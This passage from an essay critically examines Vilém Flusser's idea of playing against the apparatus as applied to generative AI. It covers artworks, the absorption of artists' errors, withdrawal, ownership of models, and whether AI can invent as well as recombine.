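They also write that the misreadings themselves play against the program, which stretches Flusser's idea too far. The detector matched regions to words as it always does, and the king's torso happened to score well as an ox. This was an error only to someone who knows what an ox looks like. Any playing began when the three researchers picked out the results and set them side by side so that viewers would notice a resemblance between a king and an ox.

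Marta Guerrini, an artist who writes in Flussera Robionica's book, asked people at the summer school to act as AIs instead of using a model. One group answered a prompt with a drawing or a few sentences, folded the paper to hide part of it and passed it on, and the next group continued from what it could see. In this adaptation of a Surrealist party game, players experience how a plausible continuation can drift away from the original request, but they don't learn where a particular model goes wrong.

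### Supplying movements the model has not seen

In *Another Body in the World*, Zhou, Xi and Zhang (2024) make a more literal attempt to put something new into the program. Their artwork *Surrealism Me* gives the user a virtual body in mixed reality, which combines digital objects with a view of the real surroundings. The body copies movements the user makes in front of a camera or takes from an uploaded video, such as kung fu moves from a Bruce Lee clip. The software stores the movements in a database, and a neural network trains on them to generate more. The user can then place the virtual body, as a giant figure, on top of a building, while a drone flies to the same spot and sends its view to the user's goggles.

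The three artists claim that users play against the apparatus whenever they make a movement that the network has not yet learned. This makes Flusser's unforeseen information something a researcher could check, for example by measuring how far each movement lies from those in the database and asking users what they were trying to do. Zhou and colleagues do neither, and their 2024 paper contains no user evaluation. A movement can also be new to the network by accident, as when somebody trips over a cable. The artists say that each new movement becomes training data, so the network's program grows to include it.

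A second paper, *Mixed or Misperceived Reality?* (Zhou, Xi and Zhang, 2025), renames the work *Surreal Me* and puts more weight on a different aim, making users notice that mixed reality is constructed. It reports a small pilot study with open-ended questions. Of seven participants who had used mixed reality before, four could feel the virtual body in the first phase, and three of those mentioned ambivalence or disruption. Newcomers mostly enjoyed the spectacle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the data are anecdotal. The questions were about how the experience felt, not whether anyone had acted more freely.

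In that paper, more participants chose a cartoon avatar than a realistic scan of themselves, and nearly the same people picked a ready-made movement from the database instead of performing their own. Zhou and colleagues think this may have to do with identity, and some participants may have been shy. Whatever the reason, their choice bears on the question of freedom, because they were invited to add something unforeseen to the apparatus and selected from what it already contained.

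## Whether the apparatus defeats those who play against it

In *Surrealism Me*, every unfamiliar movement a user makes goes into the training data, so the network learns to produce it too. Flusser thought something similar happens to all attempts to play against an apparatus. In the chapter before the one on freedom, he mentions the photographers and critics who struggle against automatic programming, then adds that apparatuses "automatically assimilate all those attempts at liberation" and enrich their programs with them. If this absorption is complete, people who play against an apparatus help improve it.

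### Absorption and correction

Flusser gives the example of a newspaper photographer who knows that the paper will print only pictures that suit it, so he tries to slip in his own political or aesthetic concerns. The editors may notice and print the picture anyway, because it enriches the paper. In a 1984 talk on art and computers, Flusser applied the same reasoning to politics. Nicolas Giraud's *Ghosts in the Machine (the Anabasis hypothesis)* quotes Flusser's warning that elections, strikes and revolutions will only make the programming of people more efficient, since any behavior against a program serves as feedback for it. Marcel Marburger's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence(s) with Vilém Flusser* quotes the German version, where Flusser adds that the programmers may be computers that learn automatically from what people do.

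The newspaper example is less bleak than Flusser suggests, because the photographer's concerns did get into the paper. Smuggling human intentions into a program is one of the four answers Flusser attributes to photographers, so he treats much the same event as a defeat in one chapter and a success in another. The photographer loses only if publication changes what the picture means. Flusser thinks this can happen, and imagines a photograph of a moon landing that passes from an astronomy magazine to an American consulate, a cigarette advertisement and an art gallery, taking on a new meaning in each place. But some deviations give an apparatus very little to absorb, and it is hard to see, for example, what a camera maker could learn from Lecourt's bullet holes.

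Philipson and colleagues argue that absorption is much worse with AI. Cameras never changed so much that photographers ran out of room to experiment, but generative models change constantly, and their developers treat the errors that artists value as defects. Philipson and colleagues say that Bayol-Thémines, Julien Prévieux and the Estampa collective could no longer reproduce the hallucinations they had got a few years earlier, because programmers learned about the flaws from the artists' experiments and corrected them. The paper gives no evidence that programmers learned about the flaws this way. Developers had good reason to stop their models from generating deformed bodies whether or not anyone had exhibited them.

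Correcting an error is also different from absorbing it. Suppose a model produces a certain strange picture once in 1,000 attempts, which gives the picture about 10 bits of information by Shannon's measure. If developers train the model on similar pictures until one attempt in eight produces it, the information falls to 3 bits. The artist's discovery has become an ordinary option, which is absorption in Flusser's sense. If they instead correct the model until the picture appears once in a million attempts, its information rises to about 20 bits. But an artist who makes 1,000 attempts then has only a 0.1 percent chance of getting it, down from 63 percent, so correction puts the picture out of reach for nearly everybody.

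Developers can correct only the copies of a model that they control. A company can revise the model on its own website, but it cannot change the copy of SDXL that Bayol-Thémines installed on his computer. The contrast that Philipson and colleagues draw between cameras and AI is therefore partly between running an apparatus at home and using one as a service. An artist who keeps an old model misses later improvements but may still prefer it, as some photographers prefer old cameras.

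Philipson and colleagues compare the artist with Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push a rock uphill forever. When an artist finds a trick, this helps the developers remove it, and the artist has to start again. Albert Camus made Sisyphus an image of life in an absurd world in a 1942 essay, and Flusser often referred to him. Philipson and colleagues reject resignation, but they also don't want to stop at Camus's conclusion that one must imagine Sisyphus happy. They think people should try to exhaust the program even though nobody can. They ask how people can bring noise, ambiguity and deviation into systems designed for predictability, and they see freedom as the ability to do this rather than as escape from the apparatus.

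This is a good reply as far as art is concerned. Unlike Sisyphus, who has nothing to show for his work, Bayol-Thémines still has his aberrant pictures, and other people can learn from them. The reply also fits Flusser's definition of play as an activity that is its own purpose. But a series of temporary successes falls well short of what Flusser hoped for. He wanted criticism to help "subject apparatus to human intention again", and he called the philosophy he was proposing the last form of revolution still open to people.

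### Linked apparatuses and withdrawal

Even a lasting success against one apparatus might be too small to matter. A summary of Giraud's article in Flusser Studies calls play "a local solution", which may work for photography or computer art but not for a society whose apparatuses increasingly work together. Giraud reasons that computers turn pictures, music, language and money into data that one system can pass to another. He cites Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game that sent players outdoors to look for imaginary creatures. By his account, its developer collected 30 billion pictures, used them to build a full-scale virtual map, and recently lent the map to a robot delivery company. A player could have found an inventive way to play the game without affecting any of this.

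Giraud sees the same problem in the success of art photography. When museums and the market recognized photography as an art in the 1980s, they honored the kind of photographer Flusser admired, but also set such photographers apart and turned their pictures into commodities. The rest of photography went on as before and became part of a huge store of data.

Giraud therefore turns to withdrawal, another of Flusser's ideas. In a passage Giraud quotes from *Post-History*, Flusser recommends retreat on the model of abbeys and convents, where the monks disappeared but the culture survived. The purpose of this retreat is to preserve human dignity. Flusser does not promise comfort to those who retreat, and he expects their ivory tower to collapse along with everything else. Giraud suggests that a photographer can withdraw by not pressing the button. Henri Cartier-Bresson and Sergio Larrain eventually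 stopped taking pictures. Garry Winogrand kept taking them but barely looked at them, and he left hundreds of unprocessed films when he died. Giraud wants people, not only photographers, to stop presenting themselves as data, so that programs can no longer detect or calculate them.

Giraud himself raises two objections to withdrawal. Monasteries pioneered organizing work by the clock, which made them forerunners of the factory. Retreats are also fashionable in Silicon Valley, and Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg both visited the same Indian ashram. Giraud answers the first objection with the abbey in François Rabelais's *Gargantua* (1534), which has no clocks. He answers the second by saying that Flusser thought of retreat as an unpleasant necessity rather than a way to work better. But neither answer shows that withdrawal is harder for the apparatus to absorb than play is.

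The effects of withdrawal also seem at least as local as those of play. Someone who leaves every online platform does very little to a system that runs on everybody else's data. Giraud can reply that withdrawal is only a preliminary step, because people need a space of their own before they can act politically. That is reasonable, though he says little about what they should do next. Withdrawal also doesn't suit Flusser's photographer, who wants to show his ideas to other people and has to take pictures to do so.

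### Dialogue between unequal players

Flusser enlarged play by bringing in other people. The photography book already explains why this might help. It distinguishes dialogue, in which people combine what they know into new information, from discourse, which distributes the result. Photographs are distributed like radio broadcasts. A viewer can draw a mustache on one, but the photographic program doesn't provide for a reply. Flusser notes that the programs of video and computer-generated images do contain dialogue.

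In *Into the Universe of Technical Images* (1985), Flusser imagined a "telematic" society in which people connected by computers would create images together. Baruch Gottlieb, in *Most-Historical Apparatus*, quotes a 1990 interview in which Flusser describes the basic exchange as receiving an image from another person, working on it, and sending it back. Marburger explains that Flusser preferred this to working alone because people with different skills and knowledge are more likely to make improbable connections. Marburger proposes that rotating groups of such people use language models together but go offline for existential questions.

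Dialogue would make play less solitary, but it relies on the same links between apparatuses that worry Giraud. Images sent between two people pass through somebody's computers, and by Flusser's reasoning in 1984 they would become data for better programs. In the text where he warns of this "totalitarianism", Flusser also imagines that it could give way to a "program democracy".

Gottlieb objects that Flusser assumes all participants in dialogue have equal agency. Dialogue takes free time, which some people have because others do the necessary work. Flusser modeled dialogue partly on the Jewish house of study, where men could debate because women ran their households. Gottlieb shows that Flusser knew about the problem. In a 1979 letter to the theorist Abraham Moles, Flusser wrote that Greek democracy rested on slavery and the oppression of women, but he did not develop the point.

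The objection applies to solitary play as well. Artists usually choose their apparatus and can risk failing with it. A warehouse worker has to use the scanner that times her every task, and she could lose her job for outwitting it. Flusser might answer that he was defining a free act, not saying who could risk one. That would be a fair answer if he had been writing only about photographers, but he presents them as a model for everyone.

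### Who owns the apparatus

In their introduction to the special issue, Lenot and Gottlieb write that Flusser studiously avoids the subject of capitalism. But in the photography book, he explains why he thinks who owns an apparatus is the wrong question to ask. He argues that nobody can program an apparatus for purely private purposes, because every program serves a higher program. He adds that people who buy a camera pay mainly for its program, not the metal and glass. He concludes that power has passed from the owners of objects to the people who program and operate them. For example, if the wind tears a poster, the advertising agency loses nothing, because it can produce another just like it.

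Flusser's main reason is automation. Apparatuses function independently of human decisions, so he thinks no one can really own them. Critics who expose the interests of Kodak's shareholders treat the camera as an ordinary machine that has fallen into the wrong hands. In his view, this hides the more frightening fact that nobody is in control.

These arguments prove less than he thinks. A company that serves a larger economy can still decide what to charge and whom to exclude. Programs are property too, and the programmers often work for the people who own them. An apparatus may run by itself for long periods, but somebody decides when to launch it, change it or shut it down.

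The best evidence for Flusser's position comes from apparatuses without private owners. In a 1991 interview that Gottlieb quotes, Flusser called the communist party's apparatus "terribly oppressive", so abolishing private ownership had evidently not been enough to make people free.

In *Flusser et l'IA générative*, Félix Jely argues that generative AI is so expensive and complex that only capitalists can own it, as with the machines of the Industrial Revolution. He quotes a passage from Flusser's book that describes how capitalists have taken control of apparatuses and diverted them from their original purpose. Flusser grants that apparatuses contain hidden interests, but in this passage he describes a kind of criticism that he goes on to reject.

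Jely can't rely on Flusser to support his argument, but his own figures support part of it. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 2022, while Flux 2 dev had 32 billion in 2025. Few organizations can afford to train models on that scale. But the developers of both models made the parameters available, so other people can run the models without paying for the training. Fewer people therefore own the means to make such models than the means to use them.

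According to Flusser Studies, Luciana Nacif's article *The Generative AI Factory* traces the production of AI through rare-earth mines, chip factories, data centers and undersea cables. Lenot and Gottlieb report that, in the article, this system concentrates power in a few hands and places the burden on vulnerable communities and ecosystems. Nacif holds that specific political and economic choices produced it. If she is right, other choices were possible and may still be, which is hard to reconcile with Flusser's claim that apparatuses function uncontrollably.

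Gottlieb says that a chatbot's design settings determine when it stops, what it refuses and what tone it takes, and that these settings reflect the owner's interests because computation costs money. He is only partly right about stopping, because a company can cut an answer off, but language models normally learn during training when to end one. Refusals are a clearer example of the owner's influence.

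Gottlieb's evidence about political bias is weaker. He tried ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi, and reports a liberal, anti-communist tendency, but gives no counts. He attributes the tendency to the use of Wikipedia as training data. If systems with such different owners lean the same way, ownership is probably not the main cause.

Gottlieb wants AI to become a common resource, which he thinks will take a socialist revolution. He concedes that new ownership would not immediately change how the technology works. Flusser was therefore right that a different owner would not make the black box transparent, but ownership still affects whether players can keep an old model, examine it or train their own.

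### Recombination and invention

Flusser's player can outwit the apparatus because it is stupid and "thinks" only by combining elements at random. Tratnik, in *Flusser on Artificial Intelligence*, believes that AI still has much the same limitation. She takes from Flusser a distinction between "true" creativity, which produces radically new ideas, and "variational" creativity, which rearranges the elements of a closed system. She thinks generative models are capable only of the second kind because their outputs derive from their training data. Marburger, starting from chance, argues that creative people have to be surprised by their own work, that calculated processes rule out surprise, and that AI can therefore only simulate creativity.

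Engineers could easily give a model real chance by connecting it to a device that measures radioactive decay and using the readings as its random numbers. Nobody would expect its pictures to become more creative as a result, so a lack of real chance is not the problem.

A different weakness of Tratnik's argument is that recombination can produce new information in Flusser's sense, even if it never produces the radically new ideas she has in mind. A mathematical proof can consist entirely of known symbols arranged by known rules and still establish something that nobody knew. Flusser himself thought that a word processor could match writers by combining words for long enough. Tratnik also suggests, as an exception, that AI may come close to invention when it makes errors, because Flusser wrote that new information comes about by mistake or pure chance.

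AI has produced some new results that were not errors. The ordinary method of multiplying two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that needs only 49. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, a system that had found a method that needs 47 in arithmetic using only 0 and 1.

In 2016, an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaGo, won four games to one against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In the second game it made a move that, according to DeepMind, a human player had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. The move was within the rules, like the new moves that Flusser's chess player looks for.

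Random combination cannot explain results like these. Each multiplication in AlphaTensor's method involves 48 yes-or-no choices about which numbers go into it and where its result goes, so there are about 10^679 ways to write down 47 of them. A machine that tried these at random would have practically no chance of finding one that works, so AlphaTensor must have been much better than chance at picking out promising steps. A system that finds what mathematicians had missed for half a century is not stupid in the way Flusser's dice are, and a player can no longer count on outwitting it. Tratnik could still say that a faster method for a known problem is not a radically new idea.

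Flusser also calls apparatuses stupid because they have no intentions, so it is a separate question whose intention a result serves. AlphaTensor's new method served people who wanted faster ways to calculate. Nobody had to play against the system to get it, because finding such methods was the task. The two-headed elephants in Kluge's film are a much smaller technical achievement, but they are closer to freedom in Flusser's sense because Kluge gave a purpose to something the model's developers would have regarded as a failure.

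Flusser's definition of freedom never rested on novelty alone, so more capable AI changes what the player can contribute without refuting the definition. His photographer searched the camera's program for possibilities that nobody had seen. When a model can do much of that searching, people have to decide what is worth looking for and what to do with the results.
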